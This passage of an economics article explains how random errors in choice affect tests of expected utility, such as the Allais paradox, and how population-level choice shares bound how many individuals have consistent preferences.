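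The evidence against expected utility also depends on assumptions about why choices vary. Expected-utility maximisers should choose the same prize in both of Osborne and Rubinstein's questions about $3,000 and $4,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the share choosing $3,000 should therefore be the same in both questions if people have different or changing utility functions but never make mistakes. The shares can differ if people evaluate each gamble with some error.

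Every chance of winning in the second question is a quarter as large as in the first, where the $3,000 is certain. The difference in expected utility between the options is therefore also a quarter as large, so the same errors have more effect on choices. With the usual formula for quantal response and a sensitivity of 1, if the difference is 1 in the first question, 73% of people choose the $3,000 option. In the second question the difference is then 1/4, and only 56% choose it. The shares differ even though everyone has the same expected-utility preferences.

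Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend checking instead whether the majority choice changes. In a survey of 143 studies, 78% reported results consistent with the usual violation of expected utility. By this stricter test, 41% showed that violation and 7% showed the reverse.

Their test is an improvement, but it can still give a misleading result if people have different preferences and also make mistakes. Suppose 60% of people prefer the $3,000 option by 2, and 40% prefer the $4,000 option by 5. With the same formula, 53% choose the $3,000 option in the first question and 46% choose it in the second. The majority switches to the $4,000 option although nobody's preferences have changed. The larger group has the weaker preference, so the share of its members who choose the option they like less rises from 12% to 38%. This outweighs the extra mistakes in the smaller group.

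### How many people must be consistent

Caliari and Petri ask when choice shares that fit the random utility model could come from a population in which nobody maximises any ranking. In their simplest example, half the people rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs third, while the other half rank steak first, chicken second and frogs' legs third. A population without such rankings could produce the same shares. Half would choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are available, and the other half would choose steak over chicken but switch to chicken. In both populations, chicken and steak each get half the choices, with or without frogs' legs on the menu.

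A slight imbalance is enough to show that some people are consistent. If 51% choose chicken from each of these menus, at least 2% must have chosen it both times, because the two shares add up to 102%. Those people are consistent, since nobody chooses frogs' legs. Caliari and Petri generalise this into an exact lower limit on how many people are consistent. If 90% of people agree with the ranking chicken, steak, frogs' legs on each of the three menus that include chicken, at most 30% depart from it on at least one of these menus, so at least 70% are consistent.

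Population statistics can show that a larger share of people are consistent when more of them agree. Caliari and Petri prove that if no more than a quarter of a population holds any one ranking, a population made up entirely of inconsistent people could produce the same choice shares. Their result covers inconsistency across menus, so the observer needs shares from at least every pair and every set of three options.

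Passing the random utility test is therefore a poor guide to how many individuals are rational. Suppose 98% of people choose chicken over steak, and 99% choose chicken when frogs' legs are also available, though nobody chooses frogs' legs. This population fails the test, because under random utility adding a dish can't increase the share choosing chicken. At least 1% of people must be inconsistent, but at least 97% are consistent. The evenly divided population passes, although everyone in it might be inconsistent.

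In a game, the observer may not be able to conclude that even an unidentified 1% of players made a mistake. Suppose 36 of the 60 Row players play Heads. That is far more than chance would produce if all 60 randomised correctly, so the observer can safely reject equilibrium play by the group. But if Column is playing Heads a third of the time, each Row player has an expected payoff of 1/3 from either side, so none of them has made a mistake. Only the group as a whole can be exploited, because a Column who knew that 60% of Row players choose Heads could always play Tails and reduce their average payoff to −0.2, without being able to identify any of them.
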